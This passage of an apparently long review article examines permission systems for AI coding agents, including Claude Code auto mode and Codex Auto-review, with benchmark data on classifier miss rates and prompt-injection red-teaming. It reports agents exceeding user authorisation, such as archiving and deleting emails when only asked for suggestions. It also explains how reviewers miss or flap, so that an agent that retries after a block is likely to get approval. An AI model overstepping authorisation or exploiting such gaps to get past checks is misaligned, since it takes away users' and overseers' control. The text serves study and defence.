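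| YOLO | A language model drafts the permission and activates it, and the agent retries until the call succeeds | The language model |

Sharma and Grossman call YOLO mode "not secure at all" apart from the log it leaves, and suggest it for experiments or for cases where a record is enough. The model in this mode works out only what an action needs, so the limits expand to fit whatever the agent tries. The reviewer in OpenAI's Auto-review instead checks whether the user would want the action, and can refuse it.

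Infer mode nominally keeps the user in charge, but the user may approve a draft without reading it closely, and hidden instructions may have influenced the model that wrote it. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A on a game and a flight booking but don't measure how often people approve bad drafts.

### Who answers by default

As of late 2026, the three companies have made different choices. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. From version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another mode. Runs started by a script or through the SDK now begin in Manual mode, where any call that needs approval fails unless someone has set up a way to answer the request.

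Since 29 May 2026, Cursor has recommended Auto-review as the default for agents on the user's own computer, and new users start with it. Cursor's cloud agents each run on a dedicated machine and never ask for approval.

OpenAI still has a person answer permission requests by default. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks, with the user as reviewer. To use Auto-review instead, a user of the desktop app has to enable it in the settings and then select it. In Codex's sample configuration, the user is also the default reviewer, and under the default approval policy the model decides when to ask.

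### Do agents ask when they should?

A request-based system depends on the agent noticing that it should ask, except where a sandbox or a rule stops it anyway. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this judgement with no such barriers. Its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, was developed from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had asked. In the paper's opening example, a user asks only for suggestions of emails she could archive or delete. The agent lists them but also archives and deletes some, though nothing important is lost.

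They built 286 tasks from the 44 cases. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing the job and which actions would exceed the instruction. The test environment leaves those actions technically possible but always offers a legitimate way to finish. The agent can also question a simulated user, who answers only when contacted, refuses proposals that go too far and doesn't volunteer what the limits are. Four models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

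The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across combinations of model, effort and harness. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort). The rate was also about the same in runs where the agent completed the task (19.1%). In matched pairs of tasks, everyday pressures led agents to overstep more often (23.5%) than planted malicious instructions did (17.6%).

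The agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. The agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user and 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. The gap remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, effort and subject area, but it doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping. Agents may ask more often on tasks where the boundary is easier to see, and they would overstep less on those tasks anyway. Agents can also ask and still overstep. By these figures, nearly a quarter of the runs with overstepping included a question to the user.

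The benchmark counts only the unauthorised actions its designers listed in advance, so the true rate may be higher. But the tasks deliberately put agents under pressure, so one in five is not an estimate for ordinary use.

An agent may recognise that an action needs permission and still not ask for it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios in which they could act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The models first judged a proposed action, then received 48 of the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools, including one for asking the user. Every model asked less often when it had to act. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but in only 4.2% of its attempts at the tasks. The two set-ups differ in several ways, including that the second never mentions permission, so the results don't establish what caused the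 drop.

The result gives some support to using a separate reviewer. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which Cursor also uses for its classifier, agreed with the human annotators more often as a judge than any other model in the study. But in each of the 12 pairs of scenarios that differed in how serious a mistake would be, it chose to act equally often in both scenarios. The human judgments are also a fairly loose standard, since they come from three computer-science students who often disagreed.

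Who can usefully answer also depends on whether the agent needs permission or a missing fact, a distinction Pochampally draws. A fixed "yes" led the agent to carry out the action in 97.5% of cases when it had asked a simple permission question, but in only a third when it had asked about timing. A reviewer that approves or denies commands can settle a permission question, but it can't tell the agent which of two files the user meant.

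Sometimes only the user knows whether an action is permitted. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on requests such as deleting the old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't include this limit. The agents proposed actions outside the permitted scope in 34% to 63% of cases when the request gave a range of tickets, but almost never when it named its target outright. The products' reviewers let most of the out-of-scope actions through.

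Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. A reviewer could only have guessed the rule, but the user could have stated it in one sentence. When Yang and colleagues added that sentence to each request and reran the 128 tasks with all three agents, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The sentence came from the answer key, so a real user's reply would probably be less exact. The agent would also have to ask for the rule, and Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

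## How accurate and consistent are the answers?

A policy engine can err by blocking a harmless action, called a false positive, or by allowing a dangerous one, called a false negative or miss. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and the false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of dangerous actions it allows. Some developers instead report recall, the share of dangerous actions the engine catches. A recall of 90% means a miss rate of 10%.

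An engine can avoid every miss by blocking all actions, or every false alarm by allowing them all, so the miss rate or the false-alarm rate means little alone. Both rates also depend on which actions the testers chose. Published miss rates for Claude Code's auto mode range from under 6% to 81%, largely because the test cases differ.

### The launch figures

For the launch in March 2026, Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had denied or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

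| | Harmless real calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick first stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage checks only the calls that the first stage flagged, so it can't catch dangerous actions that the first stage missed. Adding it removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through by clearing some calls that were correctly flagged.

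Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because it comes from actions an agent really attempted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. With a sample of only 52 cases, nine of them misses, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample also excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

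OpenAI's figures from April 2026 cover only the requests that reach its reviewer at the edge of the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on requests that users had approved in real sessions, and it approved 99.1% of them. That implies a false positive rate of about 0.9% if the users were right to approve them, but approval fatigue makes that assumption doubtful.

Trębacz and colleagues measured recall mostly on synthetic cases. Auto-review denied 90.3% of the overeager actions. It denied 99.3% of the prompt injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data, but only 90.2% once the test included destructive deletions and data tampering. They say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. On the hard version of the MonitoringBench benchmark, recall was 96.1%,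 but a run counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, even if that action wasn't the harmful one.

OpenAI's overeagerness result implies a miss rate of 9.7%, lower than Anthropic's 17%. These rates are not a sound basis for ranking the products, because OpenAI wrote its cases and Anthropic collected them from real sessions.

Cursor has published no miss rate, and its 4% block rate doesn't measure how often the classifier is right to refuse. Gomes and McPeak started with about 12 hours of internal developer sessions, removed repeated common actions and labelled the remaining 6,122 examples. They added synthetic cases for rare dangers, such as reading secrets or changing production data, and had to relabel the set whenever they changed the policy.

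All of these figures describe older versions. Anthropic has changed its classifier, and OpenAI has replaced the model behind Auto-review. Auto-review used GPT-5.4 Thinking at launch and GPT-5.6 Luna in a version that outside researchers tested in November.

### Why most refusals can be mistakes

Even an engine with a very low false positive rate can be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose agents propose 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The share of one in a thousand is an assumption. With Anthropic's launch rates for the full classifier, the results would be:

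| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous actions | 83 | 17 |
| 99,900 harmless actions | about 400 | about 99,500 |

The engine refuses about 483 actions, and about 400 of those refusals (83%) are mistakes. It rarely refuses any given harmless action, but harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones 999 to 1.

More generally, if *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of refusals that are correct is

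p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

With the same error rates, half of the refusals would be correct if about one action in 200 were dangerous, but only 2% would be correct if one in 10,000 were.

The second stage is there to reduce mistaken refusals. In the example, the first stage alone would catch 93 of the 100 dangerous actions but would also block about 8,500 harmless ones. Adding the second stage avoids about 8,100 of those refusals but lets 10 more dangerous actions through.

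Even a 0.4% rate is noticeable in long sessions. If mistakes are independent, an agent that makes 200 harmless calls has a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block. An agent that stopped at every refusal would abandon a lot of legitimate work, but one that ignored refusals because most are mistakes would also carry out the dangerous actions. Agents need a response that works whether or not the refusal is a mistake, such as finding a safer route to the same result or asking the user. Anthropic similarly says that a false positive usually leads to just one retry because the agent can carry on.

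### Anthropic's August evidence

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default and published a study comparing it with the human approval it replaces. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

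Auto mode's classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers had refused only 6 of those. Adding a person who judged commands as the testers did behind auto mode would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where mistakes couldn't harm their own files, so they may have been less careful than developers are at work. The commands were also obvious, so the 89% figure is a poor guide to ambiguous cases. Anthropic gives no false positive rate for either side of this comparison.

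In a second comparison, Anthropic used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, meaning harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, appeared without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, neither percentage is a rate for ordinary sessions.

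Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the classifier. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks that Apollo had withheld, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The withheld attacks are the better test, because Anthropic couldn't tune the classifier to them.

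Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection against Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. In Codex with Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of Anthropic's advantage here comes from the models that drive the agents. With permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of the attacks on the Claude models succeeded on average, so the classifier had very few left to stop. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded in Full Access mode, and the rate with Auto-review was less than a third of that. The test therefore provides better evidence of Auto-review's value than of auto mode's. It also left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new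 version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve everything, but objects that 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study still got through. He asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results, and doubted that any version of auto mode could stop harm hidden in a third-party software package. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do damage. Less than three weeks later, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) shared an attack that the security researcher Johann Rehberger says works against auto mode 80% of the time.

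### What independent tests found

Independent researchers have mostly tested harder cases, and the results are much worse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for jobs such as restarting services and deleting old files. Each request had a clear purpose but left the exact targets or the risk unclear. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authorisation ran.

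Auto mode's tiers were part of the cause. Edits to files inside the project skip the classifier, and they made up 36.8% of the actions. Agents sometimes edited a file to get an effect they would normally get with a command. Even among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues say their result differs from Anthropic's 17% because the workload was different, and they don't see a contradiction.

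Yang and colleagues used the same 128 tasks in their November study, with newer versions.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

These verdicts were of little use for telling authorised actions from out-of-scope ones. Codex and Qwen Code blocked a larger share of the authorised actions, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant for any of the three products. The table can't be used to rank the products because each reviewer judged a different agent's actions. The researchers also made Codex review sandboxed commands that it would normally run unchecked.

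The reviewers did so badly mainly because the requests left out the rule that made an action out of scope. When Yang and colleagues added the rule to the requests and resubmitted them, Claude Code's reviewer missed 8%, Qwen Code's 20% and Codex's between 20% and 26% over two runs. Mistaken blocks fell to 2% or 3%.

Using a stronger reviewer model did not make up for the lack of a stated rule. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but Claude Code counts a missing verdict as a block, and the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had declined to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage. On 224 authorised actions from another test, the same change raised mistaken blocks from 23 to 134. Trębacz and colleagues report that stronger models did better in OpenAI's own tests. Both results can be right, because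 a stronger model may judge a stated limit better and still be unable to guess an unstated one.

Some misses remained even with the rule in place. Codex's reviewer rates user authorisation and risk separately. In one run it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low on authorisation and medium on risk, then approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effect would be small or reversible. Other misses occurred because the reviewing model lacked information. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier command. When nine models judged such cancellations with the rule stated, they missed 60% of the out-of-scope ones without the earlier output and 4% with it.

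A command's text also may not show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, so the same command may delete only temporary files when run in one folder and the source code when run in another.

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool does hidden damage, and paired each with a safe twin that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. Claude Code's auto mode, with GPT-5.6 Luna as a substitute classifier, allowed harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% for the same agent with no approval. CARE, a checker built mainly on fixed rules, allowed harm in 69.6%. Both blocked few of the safe twins because they blocked little overall. When their reviewer judged the request, the conversation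 and the command, it prevented more of the damage but also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and shows the reviewer what changed before it becomes permanent. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and 1.0% of the twins were blocked. The gain came from observing the command's effects. When the model only predicted them from the command and the files it referred to, harm fell to 3.9% but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Caper works for changes that the computer can undo, so it has to keep the command off the network during the test. A tool that behaves differently on another occasion could still evade the check.

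### Does the same action get the same answer?

A reviewer may judge the same action differently from one run to the next. Yang and colleagues ran Claude Code's reviewer three times on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, changing nothing between runs. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, a miss rate of 42% to 67%.

Gomes and McPeak looked for this problem, which they call flapping, by running each test case repeatedly. If a case came out as six approvals and four blocks, they usually found that the policy or the prompt was underspecified, and they rewrote it. An agent that retried after such a block would succeed 60% of the time, and three attempts would give it a 94% chance of at least one approval, even if it had learned nothing about the rule.

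Other evidence on how much models vary comes mostly from grading. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of models that mark answers against a list of criteria, reports that GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict both times on 71 of the 82 items it judged twice (86.6%). Luna is also the model behind Codex's reviewer in the version Yang and colleagues tested, but permission decisions may be more or less stable than grades.

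Decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer and write no text, vary less. In the same study, one of them, Jev, changed its verdict at least once in five passes on about 3% of the items, always where its probability was close to 50%. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 questions twice to each of five decision models. Four made the same choice both times on every question, and the fifth did so on 96% of them.

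Most of an engine's errors can come from sources other than variation between runs. *Parallax* (2026) describes an engine that blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions in its strictest configuration. The paper attributes 4 of these to a language model that decided differently from run to run. The other 14 came from a small classifier trained to spot injected text, which misclassified ordinary actions, such as writing a file, as injections with full confidence. In the default configuration, which skips that classifier for the action types it tends to misclassify, the engine blocked none of the 50.

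### Fixed rules and judgement

An engine with fixed rules always gives the same verdict for the same inputs. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tests a checker whose verdict depends only on the tool call, the rules and the recorded state of the system. The checker's verdicts on 2,975 tool calls in finished sessions all matched those it gave when the paper simulated a check before each call.

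But the engine's answers are only as good as the written policy. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into fixed checks, warns that an enforcement layer without judgement carries out a policy's defects exactly as written. A fixed check based on the badly worded airline rule from PolicyBank's tests would always refuse compensation to delayed customers who kept their booking.

Rules also need facts that a program can look up. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) finds that a fixed gate reliably blocks a known forbidden step, but helps only where the state of the system determines whether the step is allowed. For example, a rule can check whether a branch is on the remote server, but not whether "clean up old branches" was meant to include it.

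The choice between rules and a model may matter less when the facts are right and the policy is complete. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared formal logic rules, hand-written risk scores and checks, and a language model. All three received the same structured description of what each tool does and what the task permits, and judged 20 test scenarios correctly. Performance dropped substantially when the researchers removed the rules about dangerous combinations, such as reading private data and then using the network. Twenty scenarios are too few to show that the methods are equally good, but the results fit Yang and colleagues' finding that reviewers improve sharply once someone states the rule.

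A model may also apply a written policy too strictly. In *PROBE* (2026), a model judge flagged policy violations in 77% of 207 cases, while human reviewers found them in 20%. The judge missed only 4 violations but raised 121 false alarms.

One way to combine the approaches is to write the rules in ordinary language and let a model decide whether each one applies. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tests this for a product sold by Beno's company, Agent Approve. A decision model estimates the probability that a tool call matches each rule, such as a rule covering actions that permanently delete data. Fixed code then uses these estimates to decide whether to allow the call, block it or ask.

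Beno used 2,643 synthetic tool calls, which one language model wrote and another labelled independently. Given a one-sentence definition of each rule, Jev caught 89.3% of the rule matches in the final test set but would have interrupted 30.6% of the harmless actions. On average, each rule gave a false alarm in 2.49% of the cases where it didn't apply, but the engine checks 23 such rules on every action, and any one false alarm interrupts the action.

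Beno then added examples of what each rule covers and what it doesn't. Jev's recall rose to 98.2%, and unnecessary interruptions fell to 4.8%. On 16 groups of tasks written after the first studies, the same change raised recall from 84.6% to 95.6% and cut interruptions from 15 to 4 of 60 harmless actions. For three strong models, the same boundaries written as ordinary paragraphs worked about as well as lists of examples, so the improvement seems to come from stating where each rule stops applying.

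## Does it help to tell an agent why it was refused?

An explanation can help an agent recover from a refusal, but the agent might have recovered without one. Measuring the benefit requires running the same engine on the same tasks and changing only what the agent reads after a refusal. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) did this on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench and found a small benefit.

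### How LeanGuard decides

LeanGuard is a fixed-rule engine written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Before each tool call, it gathers facts from the company's records and from its own log of earlier events. It then applies three kinds of rule. A permit places the call in an authorised class. A requirement is a condition that has to hold, such as that the customer owns the order. A prohibition rules the call out regardless of everything else. If *p*, *r* and *f* stand for the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply to a call, the decision is

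allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ ¬f₂ ∧ …) ∧ error-free

LeanGuard allows a call if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and all of these rules evaluate without error. The last condition matters when a fact is missing. Suppose a rule requires that an order is not already cancelled, and the record has no status for the order. A carelessly written program would find no cancellation and conclude that the rule holds. LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and refuses the call.

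Rules can also depend on whether the log shows that something has ever happened, was true at the last relevant event, or has stayed true since some earlier event. For example, a rule can require the agent to read an order's status before changing the order.

Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard's verdicts always match the formal meaning of the policy. The proof doesn't show that the policy is right or that the facts are accurate. A language model helped draft the 45 rules for the shop, the airline and the phone company, and people corrected them. The rules cover only the parts of each company's policy that a check on tool calls can enforce.

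### What the agent reads

In the paper's main example, a customer wants to exchange an item. A note planted in a tool's output steers the agent towards charging the price difference to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard refuses the call because the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange and the card isn't on the customer's account.

LeanGuard's explained denials contain a record and a hint. The record comes directly from the policy and lists the failed rules by name, such as `retail.confirmation`, with the supporting evidence. The hint only restates the failed rule in ordinary language, and no proof covers it. In one example, the hint tells the agent to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. The agent asks, the customer confirms, and LeanGuard allows the new call. A confirmation counts only for the exact action the customer saw.

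### The three-way test

Five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, attempted each of the 278 tasks once without a guard, once with bare denials and once with explained denials. That gives 1,390 runs for each condition.

| | No guard | Bare denial | Explained denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | – | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later recovered | – | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
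| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Agents made fewer calls that could not succeed when denials came with explanations. After a denial with no explanation, they repeated the same call and were refused again 30% of the time, compared with 22% after an explained one. With explanations, the 2-billion-parameter model's blocked calls per refused action fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

A recovery here means the agent met the missing requirement and then carried out the action LeanGuard had refused. The rise from 5.5% to 9.1% is statistically significant (p = 0.02), so a difference this large would be unlikely if explanations had no effect. It amounts to 14 more recoveries in 1,390 runs, or about one per hundred tasks.

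The results for completed tasks are less clear. Bare denials lowered the completion rate significantly compared with no guard (p = 0.007). The rate with explanations did not differ significantly from the unguarded rate (p = 0.21) or from the rate with bare denials (p = 0.13). Explanations may reverse about half of the drop caused by bare denials, but the experiment is not enough to confirm this.

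Agents completed 28 more tasks when denials were explained than when they were bare. Completed tasks that included a recovery rose by only 10, from 25 to 35. The rest of the gain could come from agents giving up on hopeless calls sooner and using the time better, or from chance.

Four of the five models completed more tasks with explanations, by 2.2 to 5.8 percentage points. The completion rate of the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, fell from 75.9% to 71.2%, even though its recoveries rose from 3 to 10. Sankar and colleagues looked at the 73 tasks on which that model's two guarded runs ended differently. In 51 of them, LeanGuard had refused nothing in either run, so the form of the denial could not have mattered. Of the other 22 tasks, 13 went better with bare denials and 9 with explanations, a difference well within chance.

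The runs diverged because the tested models and the model that plays the customer all generate text partly at random. This convincingly explains the largest model's loss, but it applies equally to the other four models' gains. The fall in repeated calls and the rise in recoveries are better evidence because both measure what agents did after an actual refusal.

Explanations could also do harm if they led agents to satisfy the engine while breaking rules it doesn't check. To look for this, Sankar and colleagues had a language model judge whether each run broke the company's full written policy. It flagged 9.7% of the runs without a guard, 5.6% with bare denials and 6.5% with explained ones. The difference between the two kinds of denial could easily be chance (p = 0.30). The judge was also one of the five models under test, and an audit found that some of its objections ignored facts LeanGuard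 had checked.

### The reason or the second chance?

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller comparison of the same kind in *MetaPermit*. In their engine, a language model answers multiple-choice questions about each tool call, such as whether the user's request justifies the call's arguments, and fixed rules turn the answers into a verdict. They reran 70 cases in which the agent faced planted instructions and the engine had refused a call. They tried three kinds of denial in each case, giving the agent the condition that failed, a generic notice of the denial, or nothing.

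In runs with at least one denial, the agent completed the user's task 50% of the time when given the reason, 32.5% with the generic notice and 34.9% with silence. It was denied again in 56%, 70% and 77% of those runs, respectively. Across all 70 cases, it completed 42, 37 and 35 tasks, and differences of five or seven tasks are too small to rule out chance. But the pattern matches LeanGuard's, with fewer repeated refusals and somewhat more recovery when the agent is given the reason. Silence had no security advantage here either, since the only two successful attacks occurred under silent denials.

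Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *ToolSafe*. Their guard is a language model that analyses the session, judges whether the user's request is harmful and whether a planted instruction led to the proposed action, and rates the action's safety. They compared an agent that saw this full feedback with one that saw only the rating. On tasks with planted instructions, 86.5% of attacks succeeded without a guard, 26.0% with the rating alone and 7.0% with the full feedback. The agent completed 52% of the users' own tasks without a guard or with the rating alone, and 58% with the full feedback.

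The effect is probably larger because Mou and colleagues' system relies partly on the agent to change course in response to feedback, while LeanGuard stops a forbidden call however the agent responds to the explanation. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes fail to take the feedback in fully. An agent that isn't persuaded can therefore do damage that a blocking engine would have prevented.

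Mou and colleagues also compared feedback with ending the run at the first sign of danger. With the same guard model, GPT-4o completed 42.8% of AgentDojo tasks under attack when it got feedback and 20.8% when the guard ended the run. Attacks succeeded about 1% of the time in both cases. This shows that letting the agent continue is worthwhile, but not that the agent needs a reason. The benefit may also depend on the kind of rule. When Sankar and colleagues tried ToolSafe on τ²-bench, forbidden actions took effect in 1.6% of runs, compared with 2.0% without a guard, a difference well within chance. ToolSafe's guard model was trained to detect harmful requests and planted instructions, whereas most τ²-bench violations are breaches of company procedure.

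An agent may also improve simply because it was made to reconsider. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tests this with JevAct, a gate that checks an agent's proposal before the agent changes a record or gives up on a customer. Code checks the facts in the records, and a decision model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation. If the gate finds problems, the agent gets a list of them and can revise its proposal. JevAct allows two revisions of a proposed change, after which the next proposal goes through unchecked.

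The paper also tests a placebo that sends back every proposed change once without checking it. GPT-4.1 succeeded in all three attempts on 26% of the airline tasks with no gate, 28% with the placebo and 40% with the full gate, so a second look alone barely helped this agent. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the placebo raised the same measure from 32% to 42%, as much as the full gate did, and sending back proposals at random worked equally well.

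The placebo and the full gate differ in the feedback they give the agent and in which proposals they send back, so GPT-4.1's gain may come partly from better targeting. The result for gpt-oss-120b is a reason for caution about any study without a placebo control, because an improvement after feedback may have nothing to do with the feedback's content.

JevAct helped most when it objected to an agent giving up. On the phone company's tasks, it checks whether the agent has tried every applicable troubleshooting step, such as asking whether the customer is travelling, and lists any the agent has missed. All eight agents improved, and the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 17 points. Such feedback gives the agent something to do next. But the gain disappeared when gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead of GPT-4.1, so it may depend on how the simulated customer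 behaves.

### What the vendors' recovery rates show

Trębacz and colleagues report that, in internal use at OpenAI, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of Auto-review's denials. That rate is far higher than LeanGuard's 9.1%, but it includes any acceptable route to the goal, whereas LeanGuard's includes only cases in which the agent later carried out the action it was first refused. An agent that could not delete a folder and moved it instead might count as a success for OpenAI but not for Sankar and colleagues.

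OpenAI's report also has no comparison with bare denials, and agents can still complete tasks after those. In Ma and colleagues' test, about a third of the runs with a generic or silent denial ended in a completed task. In LeanGuard's bare-denial runs, agents never recovered the refused action, but they completed 34.6% of the tasks in which they met a refusal. Codex might therefore have found another route in many cases even without a rationale.

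Codex receives the rationale along with an instruction from OpenAI to find a materially safer route or ask the user. That instruction alone might produce many of the recoveries. Anthropic's denials carry a similar instruction, so the same problem applies to its reports of agents carrying on after a refusal.

A useful test would measure the effects of the instruction, the rule's name and the full reason separately. Most Claude Code sessions return a rule name, which resembles the record in LeanGuard's feedback without the hint. Sankar and colleagues always sent the record and the hint together, so we can't tell from their results whether a name is enough. Mou and colleagues' results suggest that a short label helps less than a full analysis, but their label was a safety rating, which contains less information than a rule's name.

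### Which refusals an explanation can cure

Recovery was rare in LeanGuard's test partly because many refusals had no quick fix. Sankar and colleagues sorted all 1,613 policy refusals by what would have resolved them.

| What the agent needed | Refusals |
|---|---|
| A different tool, from its own set | 534 |
| An earlier step, such as checking the customer's identity | 298 |
| Different values in the same call | 252 |
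| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| The customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy forbids the action | 153 |

In 344 cases there was nothing to recover, and the most an explanation could do was stop the agent from trying again. Another 483 needed an earlier step or the customer's approval. The agent can learn from an explanation what is missing, but it still has to complete the step or get the approval, which the customer may refuse. In most of the 534 wrong-tool refusals, a phone-company agent had tried to operate tools on the customer's own device. An explanation might have helped in these cases, since the agent can't learn from a bare denial that it was never allowed to use the tool.

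A clear reason also helps little when the rule itself is too strict. One of LeanGuard's retail rules went beyond the benchmark's policy by letting the agent modify each order only once, and it stopped 158 calls. Agents completed 73.9% of retail tasks without a guard, 65.3% with unexplained denials and 66.0% with explained ones, so explanations recovered almost none of the loss. In the airline and phone company tasks, agents completed slightly more with explained denials than without a guard.

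On their other benchmark, DTap, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change them, and explained every refusal. The agents had no way to obtain the missing permission. Their completion rate for harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, and in travel, finance and legal work it fell to zero. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely require changing a record, it stayed at 75%.

### Letting the engine correct the call

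For the 252 refusals that needed different values, the engine may be able to work out the correction itself. LeanGuard includes a search that tries up to 32 edited versions of a call, in order of preference. It returns the first one it can prove that the policy allows. If *x* is the refused set of values, the search looks for a set *x′* among the candidates such that

EditOK(x, x′) ∧ decision(x′) = allow

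EditOK tests whether the edit still does what the user wanted. Suppose an account has a budget of 100 units, of which 60 are already spent. If the agent tries to spend another 70, the search can propose 40 instead, provided the task allows a smaller amount.

Sankar and colleagues call this proof-guided repair and ran it on the recorded refusals after the test finished. It found a permitted version for 88 of the 252 calls, usually in about two milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method and 18 charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate. The search can only find fixes among the candidates it receives, so it can fail even when a permitted version exists.

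No agent received any of these repairs, so the test can't show whether they would have helped. Some indirect evidence comes from the 22 of 88 cases in which the agent later made the repaired call on its own. Of those 22 tasks, 16 succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. But agents that found the right correction may have been handling the task better from the start.

A proof that the policy allows a call also doesn't show whether the customer wants it. Charging a card may satisfy the airline's rules, but a customer who offered a travel certificate may not want to spend any money, so the agent would still have to ask.

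## When is a true explanation no use?

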